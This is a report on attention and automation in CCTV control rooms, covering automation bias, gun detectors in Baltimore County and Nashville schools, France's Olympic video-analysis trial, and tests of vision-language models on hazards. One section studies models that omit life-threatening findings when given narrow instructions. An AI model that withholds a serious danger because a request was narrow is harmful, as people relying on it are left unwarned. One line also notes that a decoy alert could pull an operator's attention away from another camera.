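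Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested it with students in another flight simulation. Some had a monitoring aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to warn of an event, people using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people without the aid who faced the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

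Control room operators could wrongly assume that a camera shows nothing important because no alert has appeared, or see a gun in a blurred picture because the software has labelled the object "gun". The exact rates found among students in a simulator may not apply to paid operators, because the students have little at stake. But in 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found both complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent bias.

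Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both problems stem from attention. Sometimes people don't look at the information that would reveal the software's mistake. Other times they look at it and still accept the wrong answer, much as radiologists looked straight at a gorilla on a lung scan without noticing it. In inattentional blindness the primary task draws attention away, whereas a complacent operator gives less attention to something because the software seems to be taking care of it. The two can easily occur together, since the operator will usually turn that spare attention to another task.

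Operators can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone with many things to monitor should check a reliable one only occasionally, and so will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible strategy. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. This is hard in practice, and Wang and Pinto note more generally that states such as trust and vigilance are difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

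The detector at the example site misses one event in 20 years on average, so an operator who stopped looking at the cameras would probably never find out that this was a mistake. The same operator might distrust the alerts, because nearly all of them are false, and still trust that nothing is happening when there is no alert, because that is nearly always true. Dixon's experiment suggests that frequent false alarms reduce both kinds of trust, but its participants had far more chances to see the software fail.

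### What an alert takes attention away from

An alert that works as intended can also cause a miss, by drawing attention away from everything else. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull tested this by having people search a landscape for hidden targets while a display pointed out some of them. The pointers helped people find the targets they expected, but made them less likely to notice an unexpected target elsewhere, even though they had been told it was a higher priority.

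Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe (2012) found a similar problem in a task that resembled reading medical scans. They asked 47 untrained people to search noisy images for a target. For some of them, software marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the harmless objects. In the first experiment, the marks improved people's overall performance, but people missed unmarked targets more often than similar targets in images without any marks. In the second, the software helped people identify a target instead of finding it, and it neither clearly helped performance nor clearly increased misses. In both experiments, eye tracking showed that people with the software searched less of the image.

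Marks in an image and alerts on a wall of screens are different things, and neither experiment used surveillance video. The likely cost can be estimated roughly with the SEEV model. In the invented control room with 12 screens, an operator following a shoplifter had a 50 per cent chance of not glancing at an intruder at the depot within 7.5 seconds. Suppose a false alert now appears on one of the other screens and raises its attraction from 0.6 to 3.0. The depot's share of the operator's glances becomes:

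0.4 ÷ (2.4 + 9 × 0.6 + 3.0 + 0.4) ≈ 3.6 per cent

The chance that the operator does not glance at the depot rises to 58 per cent. If the operator opens the alert and studies it for the whole 7.5 seconds, the chance rises to 100 per cent.

How much this matters depends mostly on the number of alerts. Twenty alerts a day at half a minute each take up less than 1 per cent of the day, so a real event would seldom coincide with one. The low threshold would produce 200 alerts a day, which would take up about 7 per cent. The risk is greater if alerts arrive together, as they might when a storm shakes every camera on a fence, or if somebody deliberately triggers an alert on one camera to draw the operator away from another.

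### Tests with surveillance video

Researchers have done much less work on how people use detectors with surveillance video than on cockpit automation. Nastaran Dadashi, Alex Stedmon and Tony Pridmore (2013) simulated a system that detected and tracked people on CCTV and could show the operator its confidence level. They measured participants' reliance on the system, their perceived workload and their performance on a second task, which indicated how much attention they had to spare. When the system gave reliable information about its confidence, participants felt less workload and had more capacity for the second task.

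This suggests that operators can use a confidence score to decide which alerts need a careful look. The attention this saves might also help them notice something unexpected on another screen, although the experiment did not test that. The benefit depended on reliable scores. A detector that gives high scores to false alarms, such as umbrellas, would lead operators to focus on the wrong alerts.

Omnilert's AI weapons detection software runs in more than 600 American schools, but the magazine Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how effective commercial detectors of this kind are, in schools or elsewhere. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody knows yet how successful they are in the real world. Most of the evidence from real use comes from official inquiries.

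### France's Olympic trial

A French law of May 2023 allowed police forces and transport companies to try video-analysis software until March 2025. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a serious risk, and only to look for types of situation specified in advance. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network, all tested software from Wintics. Cannes tested a rival product from Videtics.

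The results depended on what the software was meant to detect. The Comité d'évaluation judged its performance broadly satisfactory for intrusions, the flow of people and traffic, and crowd density. Results were uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. The software did very badly at detecting fires as they started and people who had fallen to the ground.

The committee found the software clearly useful in practice for intrusions and the flow of people, but much less useful for crowd density, even though it measured density fairly well. Operators may need less help with density because they can usually see that a station entrance is packed, whereas they can easily miss one person climbing over a barrier when watching dozens of screens.

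The software led to only a small number of interventions. The committee also found it less useful during the Games than at ordinary events, because police, soldiers, transport staff, private guards and volunteers filled the sites and could usually see trouble without help from a camera. Users also had only about four months to calibrate the software before the Games began. According to Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, members of parliament and the committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

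That verdict is fair for the Games, but it is a poor guide to what the software could do in an understaffed control room on a winter night. The committee saw better results at places that used the software repeatedly, such as the Stade de France, where staff could adjust the cameras and their own procedures. It also found that the software's value depended on having enough people to deal with the alerts. A control room that buys the software to employ fewer operators may therefore lose much of the benefit.

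Alerts in the trial did not show what had triggered them. An operator who opened one had to search the picture for the reason, and in a dense crowd that search could become a demanding primary task. Operators who found nothing could not easily tell whether the software was wrong or they had missed something.

Measuring the software's accuracy was also difficult. The committee could not easily count the events the software had missed, for the same reason nobody can count an operator's misses in a working control room. Sometimes it was unclear whether an alert was true or false. If a suitcase stood alone for two minutes while its owner bought a coffee, people could reasonably disagree about whether the software was right to report it.

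Staff generally trusted the software and expected a lot from it. Combined with its uneven performance, this could make them complacent, but the trial was not designed to test whether operators checked their other screens less. Another trial may follow, because the French parliament has considered the same kind of experiment for the 2030 Winter Games, according to a report from the Assemblée nationale.

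### Baltimore County's gun detector

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert's gun detector in its public schools in 2023 and had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras across all its schools by spring 2024. The state's Inspector General for Education investigated the system after complaints that it was ineffective, and the resulting November 2025 report gives some of the few official figures on how many alerts remain after each check.

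Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. The company forwarded thousands of alerts to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation. Fewer than 1 per cent of these alerts required staff to notify the police.

If both figures apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four calls to the police. Those calls are less than 0.04 per cent of the flagged objects, close to the rate in the invented example with 200 cameras. The first human check saves the schools a lot of work, but they still receive more than 99 alerts that need no police response for each one that does.

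The inspector general's figures do not quite support the allegation, made by lawyers suing Omnilert, that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If a student carries a realistic toy pistol, the software is right to flag it and staff may be right not to call the police. The figure of less than 1 per cent therefore measures how often the police were needed. The share of alerts that were correct could be higher, depending on what counts as a real event. Neither figure measures how many guns the software missed.

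### The Kenwood High School alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, some students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them had been eating Doritos. The detector raised an alert, and armed police arrived 19 minutes later. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
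|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

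Police drew their guns on the student and found only the bag of crisps. Four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing the teenagers, says the complaint blames gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed because it found a possible threat and forwarded it for human review.

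The inspector general concluded that the bag alone had not triggered the alert. The student's hand was near his hip or pocket, with something extending slightly beyond his fingers, and its position and angle made the object look like a threat. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a gun was present. If that number were a true probability, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would involve a gun. This seems unlikely because fewer than 1 per cent of all forwarded alerts needed the police, although the rate could be higher for high-scoring alerts. A score can measure how closely an image resembles a gun without accounting for how rarely students carry one.

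The reviewers looked at the pictures and reached the right answer within two minutes. The school system expected a person to catch the software's mistake at this step, and in this case the score did not mislead the reviewers into automation bias. They also checked the alert even though nearly all the earlier ones had needed no police response.

The failure came afterwards. The Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the Baltimore County Public Schools procedure, only trained safety staff were supposed to validate or cancel an alert, and other administrators received it just for awareness. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, then tried to reach the safety staff and spoke to the police. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police said they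 had cleared the school grounds.

The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause somebody to overlook the cancellation message. The case was a communication failure and is not evidence of inattentional blindness, because the findings don't show that the message was visible on the screen while the principal was looking at it. The principal was concentrating on the student's hand in the video, and the message may have been in another part of the phone.

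People other than the principal could also have stopped the response. A police representative had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the police department had received it. But the school's officer and the local precinct passed on the principal's report without saying that the alert had been cancelled. Reviewers had dismissed the picture 11 minutes before the principal called, yet the officers on their way to the school received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

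The reviewers had made no mistake, so paying closer attention would not have helped. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app and hold training twice a year. The office could not confirm who attended the original training because nobody had provided attendance records.

A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the school, and that the officers found no weapon.

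## Threats that neither the detector nor the operator reports

The reviewers at Kenwood High School could correct the detector because it had sent them a picture. When a detector misses a threat, it sends no picture, so even a perfect reviewer can't catch the mistake. Checking alerts can therefore reduce only false alarms, not missed threats.

An operator who also watches live video may still notice a threat that raises no alert. ZeroEyes' reviewers cannot, because their screens are blank between alerts. This keeps strangers from watching students all day, but a stabbing in front of one of the cameras would probably raise no alert, so the reviewers would not see it.

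### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria in 17 seconds, according to Undark. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert gun detector raised no alert before he opened fire.

The school district and Omnilert explained this differently. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) quotes a district spokesperson as saying the software failed to detect the pistol. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, reports that the district said the gunman was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them. In WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company says the school used the software on about a quarter of its cameras,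 including just one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert believes the gunman kept the pistol hidden until the shooting began.

The detector missed the pistol if it was in the picture but too small to recognise, but no software could have found it if it was outside the picture. The system was working, because it raised an alert from the cafeteria camera when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. But the officers may have stood closer to the camera, so the alert doesn't show which explanation is right. Omnilert's account is more specific, though the company is defending a lawsuit.

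Omnilert adds that a person watching the cafeteria camera could not have seen the gun either, which must be true if the camera pointed elsewhere. However, about three-quarters of the school's cameras had no gun detection, and Omnilert's statements don't rule out that one of them showed the gunman. If one did, an operator watching it could have seen the gun.

The operator would have had very little time to act. Omnilert's chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon, and this shooting lasted 17 seconds. A prompt report might have helped the police find the gunman, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the shots.

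Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was watching a camera that showed the gun, so the case is not evidence of inattentional blindness. The obvious remedy is better coverage, and the district has since added the software to more cameras and installed concealed-weapon scanners from another company, Evolv.

In May 2026, a student wounded in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). One of his claims is that Omnilert failed to warn schools how much the detector depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. Operators need the same information. They also need to know which cameras run the detector, so they can tell which ones still need a person to watch them.

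### What the operator adds and loses

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector finds 90 per cent of the events in which somebody draws a gun on camera. The operator accepts 95 per cent of the true alerts and, by watching live video, spots 20 per cent of the events that the detector misses. If h is the detector's share, a the operator's acceptance rate and s the share of missed events that the operator spots, then together they catch:

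ha + (1 − h)s = (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 87.5 per cent

Together, the detector and operator catch 87.5 per cent of events, less than the 90 per cent the detector would catch alone if guards responded to every alert. The operator loses 4.5 percentage points by rejecting true alerts and regains two by watching the video. To match the detector alone, the operator would have to spot 45 per cent of the events the detector misses.

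The operator is still useful for rejecting false alarms. The hypothetical site with 200 cameras had 7,300 false alerts a year, or 20 a day. If the operator rejects 99 per cent of them, the police receive 73 unnecessary calls a year. Without the operator, the police would receive all 7,300. No police force would keep responding to that many, so in practice the detector alone would not achieve anything close to 90 per cent.

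The results are very different for a threat the detector was not built to find. A gun detector raises no alert for a knife attack, so h is zero and the operator has no alerts to accept or reject. The table assumes the operator spots 20 per cent of knife attacks on live video.

| Who is watching (illustrative values) | Gun events caught | Knife attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, with a response to every alert | 90% | 0% |
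| Detector, with an operator who sees only alerts | 85.5% | 0% |
| Detector, with an operator who also watches live video | 87.5% | 20% |

Live viewing raises the share of threats caught by two percentage points for guns and 20 for knives, so its value depends mostly on how many threats are not on the detector's list. With these figures, the operator and detector together catch more than the detector alone when knife attacks make up more than one in nine events.

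A 20 per cent detection rate is poor, but people working alone in the Laval simulator achieved about the same. An operator responsible for 200 cameras might do much worse. Live viewing can also distract the operator from the alerts. If it reduced the operator's acceptance of true alerts from 95 per cent to below about 93 per cent, the site would catch fewer gun events than with an operator who saw only alerts.

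### When both miss the same events

The 20 per cent in this example is the share of the detector's misses that the operator spots, which may be quite different from the share of all events that the operator would spot. Suppose a test shows that an operator watching live video without a detector notices half of all gun events. The operator can be expected to notice half of the events that the detector misses only if the two miss events for unrelated reasons.

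If a detector catches 90 of 100 gun events and an operator spots 50 of the same 100, their combined total depends on how many of the detector's ten misses the operator spots. If their misses are unrelated, the operator would be expected to spot five of the ten, for a total of 95. If the ten happened in dark corners or far from the camera, the operator might spot only one, for a total of 91. If coats partly hid the guns but people were visibly running away, the operator might spot nine, for a total of 99. Separate tests of the detector and the operator therefore cannot predict how well they will do together. A manager would have to run both on the same footage and count the events that neither reported.

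The way an operator and a detector work together can also cause both to miss the same events. An operator affected by automation complacency looks least at the cameras with no alerts, which are where any event the detector missed would be.

A second check is most useful when it draws on different information from the first. An operator looking at the same dark picture will probably miss what the detector missed, but a camera at another angle, a guard on foot or a scanner at the door might catch it.

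### Models that leave things out

A detector with a fixed list cannot report a knife attack if knives are not on the list. Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text, so a manager can ask for a description of the whole scene or a warning about anything dangerous. Researchers are adapting these models to surveillance. *MoG-VLM* (2026), for example, uses movement to guide one in finding anomalies.

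But these models can also leave out something important because of the task they are given, which is called task-induced omission. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this by giving the same model the same material under different instructions. A failure counted as an omission only if the model reported the same danger when asked an open-ended question, which excluded dangers the model could not recognise.

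Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing in words a scan that showed a nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The focused instruction to the model was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one was to report only the nodule, and the open one was to report all clinically significant findings.

In a second test, Shin made 48 pictures by placing a yellow star or a faint disc in different positions on 12 chest images. The models had to either count the pairs of ribs or describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected. The design resembles the study in which radiologists missed a gorilla on a lung scan.

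| Model | Danger reported, open instruction (text) | Danger reported, focused instruction (text) | Danger reported, strict instruction (text) | Star reported while counting ribs (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% | 50% |

When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79 to 96 per cent of the pictures. GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36 per cent of pictures that had none, so some of its correct reports may have been luck. None of the models made that mistake while counting ribs.

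The zeros under the strict instruction are not very surprising, because the models followed it exactly. The focused instruction is a better test, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin argues that the comparison with people is still valid despite the models' obedience, because viewers of the gorilla film were also following an instruction when they missed the gorilla. That is a fair point about how the omission arises, but the viewers could not have reported a gorilla they hadn't noticed.

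The exact rates are uncertain. Two language models judged the answers, and they read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two GPT models reported the danger 19 to 20 per cent of the time, about double the original rate. Two of the 12 source images were also not X-rays, but excluding them did not change the direction of any result.

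More capable models did not always do better. Shin gave 24 of the scenarios to three larger models. GPT-5 reported the danger in none of its valid answers under the focused or strict instruction, though only nine focused answers could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83 to 96 per cent of the time, including 96 per cent when told that mentioning any other finding would count as failure. Shin suggests that companies differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models.

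### Why this differs from human inattention

People tend to miss more when the primary task is harder, but Shin found something close to the opposite in Claude Haiku 4.5. It never reported the danger when asked a single question about the nodule, but did so 88 per cent of the time when asked three. Across the models, answers averaged 189 characters with one question and 1,046 with three, so the extra questions seem to have led to broader answers with more room to mention the danger. The GPT models reported nothing extra, however long their answers were.

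This suggests that the instruction limits what the model includes in its answer, whereas attention limits what people perceive. The evidence is not conclusive, because the open and focused answers came from separate runs. If a model describes a star in the open run, that shows it can report the star, but not that it detected it while counting ribs.

An operator who missed an event five minutes ago can catch it only by replaying the recording, whereas a model can process the same material again under a different instruction. In 24 scenarios where GPT-4o mini had left out every danger, Shin gave its reports and the original descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told it to flag any missing critical finding. Claude restored the missing findings in all 24. In 24 similar scenarios with no critical finding, it raised three false alerts, none of which invented an emergency.

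This was an easy test, because the descriptions stated each danger in words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only had to read them. A second model checking surveillance video would first have to recognise the knife in the picture. False alerts would also be a much larger problem. A model that checked each of 200 cameras once a minute would make 288,000 checks a day and, at three false alerts in every 24 checks, raise 36,000 false alerts. The rate might be much lower on video of an empty car park, but a rate that a hospital could accept for individual scans would overwhelm a control room.

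Shin tested only medical and driving material. The 36 driving scenarios showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because their dangers stood out more. The study gives reason to suspect that a model told to look for guns might fail to report a fire, though not necessarily at the same rate.

An open instruction isn't always enough either. *From Sports to Safety* (2026) compared a direct question about danger with a more neutral prompt, using videos of developing hazards. In the earliest part of one set of videos, the hazard score of Doubao-seed-1.8, a Chinese model, fell from 88 to 59 per cent under the neutral prompt, and open-source models scored below 9 per cent. Shin's open instruction did indicate what mattered, by specifying "clinically significant" findings. If control-room staff ask a model only "What is happening here?", they may get an accurate description that leaves out the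 threat.

### What video models can do now

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can warn of dangers in video without being given a list of specific threats. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 clips of situations that led to an accident and 259 clips of safe ones. The clips showed roads, homes, workplaces and medical care, and some came from home security and fixed surveillance cameras. The medical and industrial clips were computer-generated.

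Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6 per cent of the risky clips. But only 30.8 per cent of the clips had a first warning that came after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident. The model also named the right danger in only 20 per cent, the best result of any model. Models that caught more dangers generally raised more false alarms.

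Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on clips from daily life than on driving clips. It gave a well-timed first warning in 56 per cent of the risky daily-life clips and raised false alarms in 23 per cent of the safe ones. For driving, the figures were 6 and 82 per cent. Zhao and colleagues think this is because dangers at home, such as an open flame or a stranger in the house at night, look unusual, whereas traffic just before a crash looks much like ordinary traffic. If so, the models should do better on footage from a closed warehouse than from a crowded street.

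In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) compared newer models, tested in November 2026, with people who saw the same frames. Six models judged five-second views from 925 real clips, mostly of road accidents, and three people judged views from 180 of them. Half a second before the accident, people warned 84 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 69 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 66 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to warn too early. A second before the marked start of the hazard, it warned in 57 per cent of clips, compared with 25 per cent for people.

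However, the marked start of a hazard is not always a fair standard. In 29 per cent of the dashcam clips, most of the people warned of the hazard before its marked start. Zhao and colleagues counted warnings that early as mistakes, so the models were probably somewhat better than their low scores indicate.

Vasileva also tested whether the models were responding to the hazard or just to a busy scene. In 207 clips, editing software erased the road user involved in the accident. A second version changed only that road user's colour, to check whether editing alone affected the warnings. Reviewers checked 100 of the clips and found that the software had removed the road user in 81.

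| Model | False warnings in hazard-free views | Fall in warnings after successful removal (percentage points) | Clips with a warning after successful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 76.5 | 10 of 81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7% | 69.1 | 10 of 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 61.7 | 25 of 81 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 9% | 51.9 | 10 of 81 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13% | 40.7 | 31 of 81 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 4% | 17.3 | 8 of 81 |

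A person who had not seen the originals warned on six of the same 81 clips, mostly because the camera car still swerved to avoid something no longer there. The best models' warnings therefore depend mainly on the hazard itself. Zhao and colleagues had a less favorable view of earlier models, which they thought were reacting to general activity.

Current models can also miss an event because it is brief. Many systems examine only some of the frames in a video, and *Moment-Video* (2026) points out that they may skip the important ones. This is more like a camera pointing the wrong way than like inattention. Examining more frames should help, but it may not solve the problem completely. In *The Low-Frequency Trap* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash could reliably count up to 12 lasting changes in simple videos but could not reliably count brief blinks.

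The best current models can recognise many dangers that nobody described to them in advance, though they still miss some that people notice. The models were asked to look for danger, so these tests don't show how often a model would fail to report one while doing a narrower job. Most of the clips also showed accidents, and a thief who behaves like an ordinary shopper may be harder to recognise than a car about to crash.

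An imperfect model could still help with threats that are not on a detector's list. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of knife attacks at the invented site, and the operator again accepts 95 per cent of true alerts and spots 20 per cent of the attacks the model misses. Together they would catch 65 per cent of knife attacks, compared with 20 per cent for the operator and the gun detector.

False warnings are the main obstacle. A camera produces 17,280 five-second views a day, so Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 7 per cent would mean about 1,200 false warnings a day from each camera. A quiet site would probably have fewer, and several warnings in a row would often be about the same thing. People gave a warning in 13 per cent of hazard-free views, so the test may have encouraged caution. Even so, the rate would have to be far lower for one operator to check the warnings from 200 cameras.

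Cost is another obstacle. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues estimated that continuously monitoring one camera would cost from $49 a day with the cheapest AI models to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. The fastest model took 3.5 seconds to respond, and the cheap ones were too slow for live use. A site could save money by sending the model only clips that a simpler detector had flagged, but if that detector looks only for guns, the model won't receive footage of a knife attack.

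## Methods for helping operators notice more

False warnings and cost still limit how much video AI models can monitor, so control rooms depend on people to notice threats that automated detectors aren't designed to find. Several methods might help operators, but researchers have tried only some of them on surveillance video. The rest come from baggage screening, medicine or the military, or exist only as proposals. A method that reduces fatigue may have no effect on inattentional blindness.

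### Fewer scenes and simpler displays

Giving each operator fewer scenes reduces overload and the time each picture goes unwatched. Some of the better evidence from surveillance video supports this method. In the prison-camera experiment, people detected a much larger share of events with nine monitors than with 16. The main drawback is the extra staff needed to watch the other seven monitors.

A control room can also change how it displays video. According to *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, a draft standard from 2018, an alarm attracts most attention when it switches on a screen that is usually blank. This fits the finding that sudden appearances tend to capture attention. However, Schreibers and colleagues report that operators found blank monitors beside their main one distracting and uncomfortable. A blank screen also hides any event that doesn't set off an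 alarm.

Hodgetts and colleagues describe a design in which the operator flips through the cameras one at a time, with other pictures partly visible in the background. Its designers argue that people take in scenes one after another anyway. The drawback is that short events can come and go between visits. If an operator spends five seconds on each of 16 cameras, a full round takes 80 seconds. The chance that a 20-second robbery appears on the main picture at some point is:

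(20 + 5) ÷ 80 ≈ 31 per cent

An incident that lasts at least 75 seconds would always appear. The design therefore suits abandoned bags and trespassers better than street robberies.

Having only one screen to watch does not prevent inattentional blindness. More than half of the people watching the alley footage on a single screen missed the woman leaving a parcel. Removing clutter from the picture may help more than reducing the number of screens, because it makes the primary task easier. However, the evidence comes from people searching still photographs for changes, so it may not apply to unexpected events on live video.

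### Short watches, rotation and brief interruptions

Shorter watches address the vigilance decrement. Schreibers and colleagues cite advice that operators work in 20-minute blocks separated by five-minute rests to stay more attentive. In checks of railway level crossings, detection was more likely to stay high if the inspection took less than five minutes. The 2018 draft allows 20 to 30 minutes of intense monitoring before a five-minute break. For less intense monitoring, it allows three hours at a stretch and six hours a day.

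These limits are more precise than the evidence justifies. Schreibers and colleagues complain that reports of the experiments leave out basic details, such as the size of the pictures. In the 90-minute video test, generalist operators got worse with time but specialists did not, so a single limit is unlikely to suit everyone.

Rest breaks and daily limits require more staff. An operator who rests for five minutes after every 20 watches for 80 per cent of the time, so continuous cover of one post takes 1.25 people. With a six-hour daily limit, a post staffed around the clock needs four people a day, compared with two on 12-hour shifts. Operators can spend some of their time away from the screens on other work. The draft suggests that telephone calls and paperwork can give them a rest from the screens, but email and computer games cannot.

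One method is to rotate staff between tasks. One operator might watch live video while a second answers the radio and a third reviews recordings, with everyone changing places every half hour. Whoever takes over the live video has to catch up, though, and won't know whether a suitcase has been on the platform for one minute or 20 unless the previous operator mentions it.

According to the draft, giving operators a second mental task during the watch has also helped prevent missed events in general surveillance. The task should not involve looking at anything, and the operator must be able to drop it at once. The draft advises against any second task during detailed searches or safety-critical work. This seems sensible, because an operator following a suspect has no attention to spare, unlike one watching an empty yard.

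Shorter shifts address fatigue that builds up more slowly. Intersec's *Watching brief* quotes British government guidance that 12-hour shifts "may represent a greater risk to health and performance" than eight-hour ones. Eight-hour shifts need three handovers a day instead of two.

Brief interruptions are much cheaper than extra staff. They should help if detection falls because people get used to the goal of watching. Hodgetts and colleagues consider this an interesting possibility for long watches, but most of the evidence they review shows that interruptions do harm. In a simulated military surveillance task, people made decisions more slowly after an interruption, and the delay lasted longer under high workload. Operators can also miss events while they are looking away, so interruptions make more sense at an empty warehouse than at a crowded station.

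In *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend that people reviewing recordings choose when to take their short breaks, so that they can stop at a convenient point. Reviewers can pause the recording, but a live operator needs a colleague to take over.

None of this should do much for inattentional blindness, which can happen in the first minute of a watch.

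### Test events in live work

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. It addresses the prevalence effect by making threats seem less rare. Hodgetts and colleagues say that this keeps screeners more vigilant and makes them report doubtful items they might otherwise dismiss. In other words, it lowers their criterion for reporting a threat, so it should produce more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

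New airport screeners in the assessment found a larger share of the threats when threats were common, which gives the principle some support. A direct test would compare how many real guns screeners found with and without the inserted pictures, but it would be very hard to do. At a rate of one gun in 200,000 bags, researchers would need 20 million bags to get 100 guns.

British Home Office researchers Neil, Thomas and Baker suggested doing something similar in control rooms in *Threat image projection in CCTV* (2007). Software would add a threat image to the live picture at random times, and the operator would have to respond to it. The researchers wanted a test that managers could run during a normal shift. Earlier Home Office tests had used filmed video, and the people taking them knew about the test and were probably concentrating harder than usual.

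Managers would need many such tests to judge one person. An operator who reports 14 out of 20 has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. At one test per shift, 20 tests would take about a month. The results would be more useful for comparing teams, or night shifts with day shifts.

*CCTV*, a paper in *Security Journal*, provides the most direct evidence on whether inserted objects help operators. Seventy-three people watched a 90-minute video of an industrial plant, apparently in the same experiment that compared specialists, generalists and novices. One group saw no inserted objects, one saw generic objects and one saw objects related in meaning to the target behaviours. The objects appeared to improve alertness and attentional set, but the effect was not statistically significant. With only about 24 people in each group,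 the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Inserting fake thefts into surveillance video will probably help operators less than inserting fake weapons into X-ray images helps baggage screeners. Software can fairly easily add a gun to a still picture of a bag, but theft is a series of actions, so a convincing fake thief would have to move, cast a shadow and pass behind other people. If the fakes look different from the rest of the picture, operators may just learn to spot fakes.

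Another problem is that a few test events per shift would still leave events rare. The operator in the earlier example met one critical incident every four shifts, or about one in every 23,000 looks at a picture. Adding four test events to every shift would raise the rate to 17 events in 23,000 looks, or 0.07 per cent. People searching baggage images still missed 30 per cent of targets when the rate was 1 per cent. To reach that rate, the control room would need about 58 events per shift, or one every eight minutes, and each would take attention away from real events.

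Even frequent tests may not prepare operators for threats that the tests leave out, since people searching for several kinds of target still missed the rarest kind about half the time. An operator who practises on abandoned suitcases every night will probably get better at noticing them, but could get worse at noticing a man tampering with a fire exit if the practice leads the operator to expect suitcases. A large and changing set of test events should reduce this risk, but it can't include events that nobody has thought of.

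Test events may help most by allowing feedback, because operators seldom hear about what they missed. In the dashcam experiments, drivers missed fewer rare hazards when they got feedback only on their misses than when they got it on every answer. Hillstrom and colleagues similarly recommend practice in which people can miss targets and find out when they do. Control rooms could do this with recorded footage during training, which would avoid the risk of an operator calling the police about a fake gunman.

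### One person for the incident, another for everything else

While one operator follows a fight, a second person who is just watching should be much less prone to inattentional blindness. In both the shopping-centre video and the umbrella film, people who just watched were much more likely to notice the unexpected event than people with a task.

But those viewers watched short films, and a person who watches for hours without a target will get bored or find something to follow. Assigning the second person only while an incident is under way would probably be better. If a busy room has two five-minute incidents an hour, the second person is needed for ten minutes an hour, which a colleague doing paperwork could cover. The draft standard similarly recommends having extra staff on call for incidents that need constant monitoring.

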